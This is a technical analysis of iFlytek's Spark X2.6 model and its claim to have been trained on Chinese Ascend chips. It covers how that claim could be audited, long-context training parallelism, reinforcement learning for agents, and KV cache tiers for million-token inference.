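| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285B / 17B | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascend 910C |

The reports behind this table come from the organisations that did the training, and Huawei also sells the chips. The reports differ greatly in how much an outside engineer can examine.

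*Pangu Ultra MoE* is among the most detailed reports. The team built a simulator of its hardware, modelled on the 910B, and used it to compare about 10,000 possible networks before training one. It chose 61 layers, vectors of 7,680 numbers and 256 experts, eight of which process each token along with a shared expert. The simulator predicted that one forward and backward pass on the full cluster would take 15.49 seconds, and the actual pass took 17.20 seconds. An earlier setup on about 4,000 chips reached only 18.9% utilisation and 610,000 tokens per second. Later improvements raised the speed per chip by about 60%.

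An engineer can check such numbers against one another, as the calculation above does with the token rate and the utilisation, though the two match imperfectly. iFlytek reports a fourfold training speed-up but gives no token rate or starting speed, so nobody can check it in this way.

Meituan describes its model in detail but gives little information about the hardware. Its page mentions ASICs, which are chips designed for one kind of task, and "alternative hardware platforms", but doesn't name the manufacturer or country. Chinese news coverage treats the chips as domestic. Huawei also uses the term "superpod" for its own systems, which suggests but doesn't prove that it supplied the hardware. The model's weights are public under the MIT licence, unlike those of iFlytek's 293B model, so outsiders can examine the model, but they can't tell from the weights which chips were used to train it.

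Both companies may have a legal reason not to name the chip. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, because Huawei probably developed or made them with US technology. This can only partly explain the omission, since China Telecom and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute have both named the 910C since the warning.

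The institute fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the company DeepSeek had already pre-trained, to specialise in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. It used about 10,000 examples, and the model's average score on four tests in this field rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. This work is narrower than some press coverage implies. Global Times, in its report on iFlytek's launch, called it a major step from inference towards more complex training.

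The engineering result is still valuable, because the institute adjusted all the parameters of a model more than five times the size of iFlytek's. Its first attempt, which used a public recipe, reached only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. In a profile of the training, communication took up 52.2% of the measured time on the chips. The team nearly tripled the speed by reorganising the work among the chips and rewriting slow calculations. A developer that only moves existing code to Ascend chips could therefore underestimate their speed by a factor of nearly three. This makes iFlytek's large reported gains more believable, since a poor first version leaves much to improve.

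*TeleChat to Xing4* appeared a month after X2.6 and sets the fairest standard of disclosure, because the China Telecom model it describes is nearly the same size. Besides naming the chip and the number used, the report describes mundane problems that a purely promotional account would probably omit. Ordinary programs on the servers' main processors sometimes delayed one card, and thousands of others then had to wait for it. Reserving processor cores for training raised speed by 1–2% on 512 cards and by 5–10% on 8,192. China Telecom published the model's weights on 24 November, according to Local Model Watch's *Xing4.1-Preview-MindSpore* (2026).

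### The claim to be first

界面 calls Spark the first large model under full Chinese control to complete both training and inference on a fully domestic base. 王汉星 (2026), in *科大讯飞的AI预期，兑现了多少？*, interprets Liu's April remarks to investors as implying that iFlytek was then the only AI investment in China to use domestic chips for both training and inference.

This claim is wrong for 2026. Huawei had published both Pangu reports by May 2025. China Telecom, also a listed company, had been training its TeleChat models on Ascend for years, and by the end of 2025 they included models with more than a trillion parameters.

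The claim is stronger for January 2024, when iFlytek released Spark V3.5, but Huawei had already trained PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of its original Ascend 910 chips in 2021. TSMC made those chips in Taiwan, so PanGu-α counts only if "domestic" refers to where chips are designed rather than where they are made. iFlytek can reasonably say that it was early in offering the public a chatbot trained on a large Ascend cluster.

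At the October festival, Liu claimed more specifically that X2.6 was the first model to achieve breakthroughs in coding and agent work on fully domestic computing, with support for a million tokens. LongCat-2.0 is the obvious counterexample. Meituan trained it on million-token texts totaling hundreds of billions of tokens and aimed it at coding and agents, about four months before X2.6. Liu's claim holds only if Meituan's unnamed chips are foreign, or if "breakthrough", which he did not define, means a level of performance that LongCat-2.0 did not reach.

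### What an outsider would need

iFlytek's basic claim, that it trained X2.6 on Chinese accelerators, is probably true. The company has had a reason to avoid Nvidia since the United States put it on the Entity List, and it has worked with Huawei on training clusters for three years. Its shares trade in Shenzhen, so misleading investors about the hardware would carry legal risk. None of this is direct evidence of which machines ran the training, and reports that sound more definite do not add any. Dobler (2026), in *iFlytek Spark X2.5*, states that iFlytek trained the previous model entirely on Huawei chips, which is more specific than the company's own announcement of "domestic computing power".

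The easiest way for iFlytek to make the claim more checkable would be to publish a technical report that gives the chip, the number of cards, the framework, the number of tokens and the speed in tokens per second. Outsiders could then check whether the figures are consistent with each other and similar to those of China Telecom and Huawei. A company could invent consistent figures, but they would have to convince the many engineers who now know what training on Ascend looks like.

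If the 293B model's weights were published, comparing them with those of other models could show whether iFlytek started from another company's network, which might itself have been trained on Nvidia cards. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the parameters of Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller Huawei model, with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and alleged that Huawei had built on Alibaba's work. Huawei denied it. The weights would not show which chips iFlytek used, because a parameter file does not record the hardware that produced it and can run on several makers' chips. 快科技, for example, lists Nvidia among the supported platforms for iFlytek's small X2.5 models.

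To test the hardware claim directly, an auditor would need saved copies of the model from different points in training, along with the data and settings used between them. The auditor could repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of training on the chips iFlytek names and compare the result with the next saved copy. Different chips add numbers in different orders, which can change the result because of rounding. In one common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. If iFlytek had fixed the order of its calculations, the right chip and software should reproduce the saved copy exactly, and an Nvidia card would usually produce a different result. Developers often don't fix the order in large training runs because leaving it free is faster. In that case, the test would show only that the records are roughly right.

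Even an exact match would cover only the stretches of training that the auditor repeated. The word "fully" also means that no Nvidia cards were used for failed runs, small experiments or the production of synthetic training data. An auditor could check that only with the records of every cluster iFlytek owned or rented during the period. To check where the parts came from, someone would have to open a sample of the cards, as TechInsights did with the 910C, and identify who made the dies and the memory.

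## Training on long tasks with limited memory and bandwidth

The fourfold training speedup that Liu announced comes from a method iFlytek calls "dynamic parallel training for long-horizon tasks". It addresses a problem with training one model on texts of very different lengths, which a million-token context window requires.

### Why mixed lengths waste hardware

Suppose one group of cards receives a text of 1,048,576 tokens, and a second group of the same size receives 128 texts of 8,192 tokens each. Both groups have the same number of tokens. Full attention, however, compares every token with itself and with all earlier tokens of the same text, which makes *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 pairs for a text of *n* tokens:

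1 × (1,048,576 × 1,048,577 ÷ 2) ≈ 550 billion pairs

128 × (8,192 × 8,193 ÷ 2) ≈ 4.3 billion pairs

The long text needs about 128 times as many comparisons, but the difference in total work is smaller because most other calculations depend only on the number of tokens. In the hypothetical model used earlier, with 50 layers and vectors of 6,000 numbers, comparing a pair of tokens takes about 1.2 million operations. A token in the long text has about 524,000 earlier tokens on average, so attention adds about 630 billion operations to the 60 billion for the active parameters. In a short text, it adds only about 5 billion. The first group therefore has between ten and eleven times as much work as the second.

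The training program can update the parameters only when both groups have finished. The second group is idle for about 90% of that time, which wastes almost half of the hardware.

Limiting how far back attention reaches, as most layers of the 4B model do, reduces the imbalance. If three-quarters of the layers in the hypothetical model attended only to the previous 512 tokens, the first group would have about 3.5 times as much work as the second.

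Training on long texts also takes a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the activations of every token. A program can save memory by keeping only one vector per token and layer and recomputing the rest, which adds about a third to the computation. Even then, the vectors for 1,048,576 tokens take up 629 GB in the hypothetical model. They would nearly fill ten 64 GB cards, leaving too little room for the model.

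A developer could avoid the imbalance by training only on long texts, but the model would probably get worse at short ones. *ByteScale* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found this effect. It also cites Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, in which adding 0.1% of long data to the usual short data gave the best results across both lengths.

Long texts are also rare in ordinary training data. In a dataset that the TikTok owner ByteDance uses for long-context training, nearly 80% of the texts have 4,000 tokens or fewer. Only 0.05% reach 2 million tokens, but these contain 12.1% of all the tokens.

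### Five ways to split the work

Developers can divide a training run among cards in five main ways, and a large run usually combines several of them.

| Method | What each card holds | What the cards exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and its own texts | Corrections to all parameters, once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | A part of every large matrix | Partial results, several times per layer |
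| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | One vector per token wherever one group of layers ends |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Token vectors on their way to and from the experts |
| Context parallelism | A piece of each text | Keys and values, in every attention layer |

Data parallelism is the simplest method, but it does not reduce the memory required, and the 4.7 TB training state of a 293B model cannot fit on one card. A common variant therefore divides the training state among the cards and collects each layer's parameters just before they are used. This saves a lot of memory but increases traffic between the cards.

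Tensor parallelism reduces the memory each card needs for parameters, but the cards must combine their partial results before a layer can continue. Developers usually restrict it to cards in the same server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism needs much less traffic, so it can extend across servers. Its main drawback is idle time. The last group of layers is idle until the first portion of data reaches it, and the first group runs out of work at the end of the forward pass. With four groups and eight equal portions, the cards are idle for 3 of every 11 time slots, or 27%. With 32 portions, this falls to 9%. Unequal portions create further delays. In an example with four groups of layers, Ge and colleagues found that one pipeline spent over 30% of its time waiting for another that had received longer texts.

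Expert parallelism suits a mixture-of-experts model because most of the model's parameters are in the experts. But it causes the heavy traffic described earlier, and it does not by itself shorten the text each card must process.

Context parallelism is the only method that splits the text itself for attention, so it matters most for very long contexts. In the ring version, each card keeps the queries for its own piece of text and passes keys and values to its neighbour. The cards repeat this until each query has been compared with all the keys it needs. Doubling the length of a text doubles this traffic but quadruples the number of comparisons. With a very long text, the cards can therefore transfer the next block while they are still calculating with the current one, so the transfer adds almost no time. With a short text, the calculation finishes before the transfer does, and the cards have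 to wait.

Later tokens have more earlier ones to compare with, so if each card got one equal piece of the text, the cards with later pieces would have more work. One solution for four cards is to cut the text into eight pieces and give the first card pieces 1 and 8, the second card pieces 2 and 7, and so on. Ge and colleagues apply this to each text separately, even when several share a batch.

iFlytek has described its own choice for one model that it trained on Chinese chips. According to *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report*, its speech model used eight-way expert parallelism for inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. When iFlytek raised the limit to 32,000, it added four-way context parallelism, which leaves about 8,000 tokens per card for the longest inputs. The split stayed the same throughout each training stage, so the report offers no example of the dynamic method.

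### The cost of one split for every length

At 8,192 tokens per card, a text of 1,048,576 tokens needs 128 cards. With a fixed split, the training program has to use a group of 128 cards for every text, so it cuts a text of 8,192 tokens into 128 pieces of 64 tokens, even though the text would fit on one card.

Programs usually pack short texts together to fill the million-token window, so that each card still has about 8,000 tokens. This equalises memory use, and a mask prevents tokens in one text from attending to tokens in another. But the keys and values still have to travel around the whole group, and a pack of short texts involves far fewer comparisons than one long text.

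In *FlexSP*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how much oversized groups slow training on 64 Nvidia A100 cards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 512 texts of 8,000 tokens each and changed only the group size.

| Cards per group | Time per update | Share spent on communication |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.9 seconds | 7.8% |
| 16 | 29.1 seconds | 31.4% |
| 32 | 34.9 seconds | 42.4% |
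| 64 | 37.6 seconds | 51.9% |

The calculations themselves took roughly 19 seconds each time. The largest jump comes between 8 and 16 cards, where a group first has to use the slower links between servers. Texts of 128,000 tokens needed groups of at least 32 cards, so including them with a fixed split would have made the 8,000-token texts take 67% longer than in groups of eight.

The effect is much stronger with longer contexts. Ge and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model with a context of 2 million tokens, which required groups of 256 cards. Communication then took up 97.6% of the time spent on a typical portion of data.

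### What iFlytek reports about its method

界面 reports that iFlytek's method automatically separates long tasks from short ones, then uses several kinds of joint scheduling to run them on the existing hardware. 澎湃新闻 says the method assigns computing resources according to task length. Both report a gain of about four times for very long contexts. The Chinese wording, *tisheng 4 bei*, can strictly mean an increase to five times the old level, but Liu compares a year with three months, which suggests that he means four.

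iFlytek has not given a baseline, a number of cards or the mix of text lengths behind this figure, and it does not seem to have published a paper on the method. The baseline matters most. Against a single split sized for a million tokens, almost any method that varies the split would show a large gain. Against a well-tuned system, the same method might gain very little.

Reports differ somewhat on the cause of the original problem. According to China Education News, Liu said that limited memory bandwidth had made very long contexts slow to train and hard to fit. 澎湃新闻 lists memory and bandwidth as separate limits, which makes more sense because low bandwidth can slow training, but the amount of memory determines whether a text fits. A card with half the memory holds about half as many tokens, or fewer after accounting for the memory the model uses, so a long text needs at least twice as many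 cards. Using this larger group also increases the traffic between cards for short texts.

### Published methods that vary the split

Other research teams have published systems that fit the same general description. iFlytek has not said that it uses any of them, but their designs suggest how its method probably works.

FlexSP, from Peking University, ByteDance and Beihang University, divides the cards into groups of different sizes for each batch. In one example, 64 cards process one text of 100,000 tokens and four texts of 48,000 tokens each. A fixed split gives two groups of 32 cards, while FlexSP uses one group of 32 for the longest text and four groups of eight for the others. This cuts the communication time for the shorter texts from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds, while the calculations still take 2.8 seconds. A solver chooses the groups and distributes the texts so that all groups finish at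 about the same time. In the team's experiments, FlexSP was up to 1.98 times as fast as existing systems.

ByteScale runs on a much larger ByteDance cluster, with more than 12,000 cards. It gives each text only as many cards as the text needs. With 128 cards, for example, 96 can process a text of 768,000 tokens while each of the other 32 processes 8,000 tokens by itself. Cards with less work also receive more portions of data before the next update. This doesn't change the result mathematically, because the program adds up the corrections from all tokens in the batch, regardless of which card produced them.

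ByteScale also moves some activations to the memory of the servers' main processors and fetches them back for the backward pass. If a text is long enough, the calculations take longer than the transfer, so moving the data adds little or no time. This frees memory on the cards, so the text needs fewer of them. The method could be especially useful on cards with little memory, if their connection to the main processor is fast enough.

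Ge and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 cards:

| Parts in use | Speed relative to the fixed split |
|---|---|
| Groups that match the length of each text | 1.59× |
| Also moving activations to main memory | 2.01× |
| Also balancing the work between cards | 3.69× |
| Also a faster system for loading data | 3.89× |

Separating texts by length was the first step, but balancing the work between cards brought the largest gain. In one update without balancing, a card finished after 1 minute 41 seconds and then waited almost three minutes for another. iFlytek's "joint scheduling" may refer to similar balancing, which could account for most of the scheduling's gain.

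ByteScale's largest speedup was 7.89 times, for a dense model with a 2-million-token context. Models that also used pipeline parallelism, including two mixture-of-experts models, sped up by 3.42 to 4.28 times on the same data. iFlytek's figure falls within that range, but its context window is only half as long. Each time the context doubled, speed fell by nearly half on average with the fixed split, but by only about 7% with ByteScale. If those averages hold for each model, the pipeline models' speedup at 1 million tokens would be roughly 1.8 to 2.3 times, which is below iFlytek's figure. iFlytek may have started from a less efficient fixed split, or its figure may include other improvements.

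The closest published test on Chinese hardware found smaller gains. *Efficient Scaling of LLM Training with Flexible Context Parallelism* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei, tested on 64 Ascend 910C processors. FlexSP usually has to use group sizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, because it divides attention by heads, the parts that run in parallel. The Ascend system uses the ring version of context parallelism, which works with any number of processors. For one batch, it divided 32 processors into one group of eight, two of six, one of four, two of two and four single processors. This was 1.27 times as fast as using four groups of eight.

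The main processor plans the next batch while the Ascend processors run the current one. With 64 processors, planning took 0.9 seconds and the calculations took 11.65 seconds, so planning caused no delay. The system changes only the context-parallel groups, because changing the tensor or pipeline split during training would require moving the model's parameters between processors, which would take too long.

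On text, the Ascend system was between 1.05 and 1.37 times as fast as the better of two established systems. It was 2.24 times as fast on an extreme batch with one text of 128,000 tokens and many of 2,000 to 8,000. These tests used dense models with up to 8 billion parameters and much shorter contexts than iFlytek's, so they don't rule out a fourfold gain. The results suggest that the gain depends more on how much the text lengths vary than on the make of the chip.

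In FlexSP and the Ascend system, a card belongs to only one group at a time. *NSP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer ByteDance system, lets small groups overlap with larger ones. Before a single update, a card can process its share of a long text together with 63 other cards, then use its remaining time for short texts of its own. The team tested mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 235 billion parameters on 64 Nvidia cards, with contexts of up to 384,000 tokens. NSP was up to 1.48 times as fast as a fixed split and up to 1.16 times as fast as FlexSP.

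The team also tried a simpler version that used either the largest possible group or a single card. It was sometimes slower than FlexSP when a batch contained many texts of medium length. If iFlytek sorts tasks into just "long" and "short", as 界面's description could imply, its method would have the same weakness. Nvidia has published a guide to dynamic context parallelism in its Megatron Core training library, so varying the split is no longer confined to research systems.

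These results make a fourfold speedup on very long texts plausible, especially compared with a fixed split that works badly for short texts. But if very long texts took up 20% of the original training time, that speedup would reduce the total by only 15%.

### Reinforcement learning for agents

Reinforcement learning makes the lengths even more uneven, because the model produces the training texts and some attempts take far longer than others. An agent might need 100 steps for a programming task. If it writes 500 tokens and receives 2,000 tokens of tool output at each step, the context grows to 250,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the writing alone takes about 17 minutes. Running the tools, for example to test code, takes additional time.

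Generation uses the cards inefficiently. By the earlier estimate, a layer that selects four of 64 experts needs about 3,200 tokens at once to keep a card's arithmetic units busy. A single long text provides enough tokens during training, but each attempt provides only one token at a time during generation, so the cards would have to work on 3,200 attempts at once. Even if the KV cache took up no more memory per token than in the 4B model, storing that many contexts of 250,000 tokens would need about 29 TB, the memory of some 460 cards with 64 GB each. In practice the cards work on fewer attempts and spend much of their time reading memory. Generation can therefore easily take longer than the updates that follow it, although it needs only about a third as much arithmetic per token.

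Attempts also finish at different times. If 63 of 64 attempts finish within 15 minutes and the last one takes an hour, a program that waits for all of them leaves most of its capacity idle for 45 minutes. It could start new attempts in the meantime, but some of the results would come from an older version of the model, which can make training less stable. It could also stop attempts after a time limit, but that would remove many of the long tasks the developer wants the model to learn.

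The model learns nothing from many of its attempts. If it solves a task one time in ten, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight attempts in a group fail. A method that only compares attempts within a group then has no better attempt to reinforce, so the group's computation is wasted. More computation is wasted with agents because a failed attempt may run for as long as a successful one.

Dynamic parallel training could help with the updates, because the finished attempts vary in length. It would not speed up generation, which depends on the same techniques as serving the model to users. None of the launch reports says whether the fourfold figure covers any part of reinforcement learning.

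Liu said at the festival that iFlytek had gone through two to three training runs to solve "these basic problems" with X2.6, 界面 reports. He did not say whether the earlier runs failed or whether each run covered all of training. By the estimates above, three complete pre-training runs on 10,000 cards would have taken between almost four and just over seven months. More likely, some of the runs were partial, or Liu counted the training of X2.5 as one of them. Repeated runs would not be surprising, since some faults become serious only on a large cluster, as the processor delays at China Telecom did.

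## Serving a million-token context

Memory and bandwidth are short again when users run the finished model, because the cluster has to hold a separate context for each user. To deal with this, iFlytek uses a four-tier cache and spreads the work across different Chinese chips.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the cards can handle thousands of them in parallel and use each parameter many times per read from memory. Arithmetic speed usually limits this phase. Prefill fills the KV cache and ends with the first token of the answer.

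The second phase, decoding, produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the cards read the active parameters and, with full attention, the user's entire KV cache, but do little arithmetic with each number, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Users in the same batch can share one read of the parameters, but each has a separate cache, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the cache reading per user.

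*Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system behind Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The system has separate limits for the two phases, one on the time to the first token and the other on the time between later tokens. In a sample of real requests, the average prompt had 8,590 tokens and the average answer had 182.

### The size of the KV cache

The calculation for the 4B model's cache follows a general formula, which gives the size in bytes:

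2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

A KV head is a part of the attention layer that stores one key and one value for each token, hence the 2, and the head size is how many numbers each of them has. iFlytek has not published these figures for the 293B model, so the following example uses an assumed design with 60 layers, 8 KV heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers:

2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes, or about 246 KB per token

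245,760 bytes × 1,048,576 tokens ≈ 258 GB

One user with a full context window would need slightly more than 256 GB of memory, the total of four 64 GB cards. Huawei's Atlas 800I A2 server has eight of these cards, according to Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend*. At 8 bits per parameter, the 293B model's weights take up 293 GB of the server's 512 GB, which leaves 219 GB, too little for one full window. Two servers that share one copy of the weights have 731 GB left, enough for two full windows.

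A different design could need much less memory. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve its size. DeepSeek V3 compresses its keys and values to about 70 KB per token, according to Tan (2025). At that rate, a full million-token window would take about 73 GB.

Memory bandwidth matters as much as capacity. If each of the 16 cards reads 1.6 TB per second, the rate of the Ascend 910B, reading the 258 GB cache takes 10 milliseconds per generated token, while reading the active parameters takes just over one. Reading the cache therefore takes up most of the decoding time in a very long context.

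光锥智能's *从暴力堆卡到精细设计* (2026), a column on DoNews, reports that iFlytek trained X2.6 with "dynamic sparse attention", but does not explain how the model selects the earlier tokens to attend to. If the assumed design picked 2,048 tokens out of a million, the cards would read about 0.5 GB per generated token, plus whatever the selection requires, instead of 258 GB. The next token may need a different selection, so the system usually still has to store the whole cache. Sparse attention therefore reduces the need for bandwidth much more than the need for memory capacity, and the column notes that a million-token cache far exceeds the memory of a Chinese chip.

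### How a four-tier cache works

iFlytek has not named its four tiers in any of the launch reports. 光锥智能 writes only that rarely used data sinks to cheap storage while frequently used data stays quickly accessible. Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, has described a comparable product, ParaCache, in more detail. The table follows 陶然's *中科曙光新一代词元加速方案* (2026), a report on the technology site IT168.

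| Tier in Sugon's ParaCache | Where it is | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory on the accelerator cards | Blocks in constant use |
| 2 | The servers' main memory | Blocks in moderate use |
| 3 | Solid-state drives (SSDs) in the server, and flash storage that several servers share | Blocks for later reuse |
| 4 | A large storage pool for the whole cluster | Rarely used blocks |

A new block of keys and values starts in the first tier because the card computes it there. Software then copies it to the lower tiers. Huawei's Unified Cache Manager (UCM) does this with a chain of programs. UCM's *Ds3fs Store* describes a version in which one program moves blocks between the card and main memory, and a second moves them between main memory and 3FS, DeepSeek's distributed file system.

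When another request arrives, the system must check whether it begins with text the model has already processed. Mooncake splits each prompt into blocks of 512 tokens and computes a short identifier, called a hash, for each block from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. Two blocks therefore get the same hash only if their tokens and all the tokens before them match. The earlier tokens must match because attention mixes them into later ones, so the same paragraph has different keys and values after a different beginning.

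Qin and colleagues give an example of two real requests, with 6,955 and 6,472 tokens. Their first 12 identifiers match, so the second request can reuse 12 × 512 = 6,144 tokens, or 95% of its input. Huawei's inference software for Ascend similarly looks up shared beginnings in a table of hashes and reuses them only if they fill at least one block, according to MindIE LLM's *Prefix Cache*. An application that puts the current time at the top of every prompt would prevent all the text after the time from matching.

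Sharing a cache among customers can leak information, because a fast first token suggests that somebody has recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) used these timing differences to detect caches shared between users at seven providers. A provider can prevent this leak by giving each customer a separate cache, though this reduces cache hits. The launch reports don't cover whether iFlytek separates its caches or how long it keeps the stored blocks, although data security is central to its marketing.

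When the cache fills up, the system must move or delete blocks. A common rule evicts the block that has gone unused the longest. In a simulation on Kimi's requests with room for 10,000 blocks, this rule had a hit rate of 46%, compared with 40% for a rule that evicts the least frequently used block. More than half of the blocks were never used again, while a few were read tens of thousands of times. Mooncake copies these popular blocks to several servers so that requests don't queue for them.

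Other systems keep caches for fixed periods. DeepSeek keeps agent caches for three days, so that they last through a weekend, and chat caches for seven, according to ITBear's *100PiB缓存池撑起低价Token AI推理成本账怎么算* (2026). Its SSD pool holds about 100 PiB, which would be enough for about 437,000 full windows of the assumed design. ParaCache lets each application set its own retention period, and moves blocks based on how often requests use them and how full each tier is.

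### When fetching beats recomputing

A stored block is useful only if the system can fetch it faster than the cards can recompute it. Suppose the assumed design has 64 query heads sharing the eight KV heads, and each of the 16 cards performs 150 trillion useful operations per second. With full attention, the cards would then take about eight minutes to process a million-token prompt. DeepSeek recommends that each storage server deliver at least 40 GB per second, and at that rate the prompt's 258 GB of stored blocks would arrive in 6.4 seconds.

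For short texts, whether fetching is faster than recomputing depends on the connection speed. Near the beginning of a prompt, the 16 cards need about 25 microseconds per token, so fetching 246 KB is faster only above roughly 10 GB per second. At the end of a full window, each token has a million earlier ones to attend to, and fetching is faster even at 0.3 GB per second. Sparse attention narrows the gap. If each token attended to only 2,048 selected tokens, computing the whole prompt would take about half a minute, plus the time to select them.

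Fetching can also overlap with computation. DeepSeek first copies the blocks into main memory, then sends them to the card layer by layer, so the card can work on one layer while the data for the next arrives. If a transfer fails, the system may need to recompute the data. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, has an option to do this on Huawei's chips, but by default the request ends with an error, according to its *KV Cache Pool(Ascend Store)Deployment Guide*.

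澎湃新闻 lists "adaptive storage-compute coordinated inference" among iFlytek's techniques. The name suggests a system that switches between fetching stored data and recomputing it depending on the load, but iFlytek has not explained the technique.

iFlytek also calls its cache the first with four tiers on entirely Chinese devices. That is doubtful, because Sugon launched ParaCache on 28 August 2026, eight weeks before the festival, and 陶然 reports that Sugon had validated it on its own cluster of 100,000 cards. iFlytek may have had its system running earlier, but the launch reports give no date.

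### The hit rate and the 4.5-fold gain

According to 界面, Liu said that optimisation had raised the KV cache hit rate from 63% to 95.7% and inference efficiency by 4.5 times. If the rate counts tokens, as is usual, the cards now process 43,000 of every million input tokens, down from 370,000, a drop of about 88%.

The overall gain must be smaller because the cache saves work only in prefill. Decoding takes as long as before, and fetching blocks adds some time of its own. If prefill took up a share *p* of the cards' time before the change, and its work fell in proportion to the misses, the speedup is

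1 ÷ (*p* ÷ 8.6 + 1 − *p*)

| Share of time spent on prefill before | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.8× |
| 75% | 3.0× |
| 88% | 4.5× |

The higher hit rate could thus account for the entire 4.5-fold gain only if prefill had taken about 88% of the time. That is possible for agents, which read far more than they write. But the tokens that still miss the cache tend to be the newest ones, at the end of the context, where full attention requires the most computation per token. In the assumed design, the last token of a full window takes about 35 times as many operations as the first, so prefill work may fall proportionally much less than the number of misses.

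Other techniques probably contributed to the 4.5-fold gain. 澎湃新闻 attributes it to the cache together with distributed inference and the adaptive method. 吕 limits the figure to "related" inference efficiency, without specifying what that covers.

Sugon tested a 70-billion-parameter model on eight cards through several rounds of conversation, according to 陶然's *从训练到推理* (2026). By the eighth round, the first token took 293 seconds with card memory alone, 54 seconds with a cache on the server's own SSDs and 29 seconds with shared flash storage. Compared with the server's SSDs, the shared storage cut the wait almost in half but raised peak throughput by only about 7.4%. A storage researcher interviewed under a pseudonym in 雷峰网's *华为已为KV Cache单独做存储，专用SSD规格却还没定下来* explains that once the stored keys and values are back on the card, the speed of later tokens depends on the card's own memory.

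Results for whole systems vary just as widely. In xLLM, an open-source inference program from the Chinese retailer JD.com, reusing shared prompt beginnings cut total delay by 10% with a small model, according to *Prefix Cache 优化*. Mooncake handled 75% more requests on Kimi's real workload, and its throughput rose by up to 525% in simulated cases. iFlytek's figure lies between Mooncake's two results, which makes it believable, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of requests it comes from.

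### Why the workload matters

The hit rate depends on what users do. The agent from the reinforcement learning example adds 2,500 tokens at every step. If it resends its whole context each time, it sends 12.6 million tokens over 100 steps, of which only 250,000 are new, so a cache that never loses a block would have a hit rate of 98%. Over 20 steps, the rate would be 90%.

In Kimi's sample, by contrast, even unlimited storage gave a hit rate of only 55%, because the rest of the text was new. iFlytek must therefore have measured its 95.7% on a workload with much more repetition, which fits its emphasis on agents. Alauda, a software vendor, reports about 90.9% for one Ascend deployment in its documentation, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, so a rate above 90% is not extraordinary on Chinese hardware.

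iFlytek has not disclosed whether both of its rates come from the same workload. If the first came from ordinary chats and the second from long agent tasks, much of the rise would be unrelated to the cache. iFlytek also has not disclosed the baseline for the efficiency figure, which could be an older version of its software, a system with no shared cache, or the same software with one feature switched off.

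摩羯商业评论's *大模型进入“省Token”时代，科大讯飞把AI拉回任务本身* (2026), a business commentary, attributes both figures to iFlytek's own evaluation and warns that customers' costs will not fall in the same proportion. iFlytek does charge less than a tenth as much for a cached input token as for a new one. For comparison, the public InferenceX benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis shows the distribution of input and output lengths, the time to the first token and the cache hit rate over time. An engineer could use those details and the number of cards to interpret the 4.5-times figure.

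The researcher told 雷峰网 that raising the hit rate from 90% to 95% halves the tokens left to process. But it may take much more storage, because users rarely need the remaining blocks. This need for extra storage is the main reason for the cheaper tiers. A storage executive, also speaking under a pseudonym, estimated that main memory costs tens of times as much as SSDs of the same capacity.

### Dividing inference among different chips

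Distributed inference spreads one model, and sometimes one request, over several servers. iFlytek says its version works across different kinds of Chinese chip and solves the problem of long tasks that run too slowly or don't fit.

The most natural way to divide the work is by phase. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) reviews Mooncake and several other systems that use one group of servers for prefill and another for decoding, which lets the provider choose hardware for each. Of Huawei's two Ascend 950 versions, the 950DT would suit decoding and the 950PR would suit prefill, where the 950DT's faster memory would be mostly wasted. In November 2026 ITBear reported a threefold efficiency gain from a similar arrangement, in which Chinese chips handled part of the prefill and high-end cards concentrated on decoding.

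In Mooncake, a scheduler assigns each request a prefill server and a decoding server. The prefill server loads whatever part of the prompt is already in the cache and computes the rest, sending each layer's new keys and values to the decoding server as it finishes that layer. When everything has arrived, the request joins the decoding server's batch. The scheduler has to weigh a prefill server that already has most of the prompt cached against one that is less busy. DeepSeek avoids much of this conflict by keeping the cache in separate storage that every server can reach, which also protects the cache when a server fails.

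For very long prompts, Mooncake uses several servers for prefill. It splits the prompt into chunks, usually of more than 1,000 tokens each, and processes them with pipeline parallelism. This shortens the wait for the first token.

Mixing chips from different makers is harder because the decoding chip must be able to read the keys and values the prefill chip wrote. Both chips need the same number format and block layout, or software has to convert the data during the transfer. The two groups may also divide the attention heads among different numbers of cards. The transfer needs a fast network too, because under the assumptions above, 16 cards processing short prompts would produce about 10 GB of keys and values per second.

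iFlytek has not said which chips it combines or whether it separates the phases. Its work with Cambricon and Hygon chips makes a mixture of makers possible, but "heterogeneous" could also refer to two generations of Ascend.

### The 10,000-card cluster

Global Times calls the 10,000-card cluster that runs X2.6 an inference cluster, but 光锥智能 reports that iFlytek both trained and served the model on a 10,000-card cluster called Feixing-2. If so, the cluster size assumed in the training estimates above is about right, though training and serving could not both have used all the cards at the same time.

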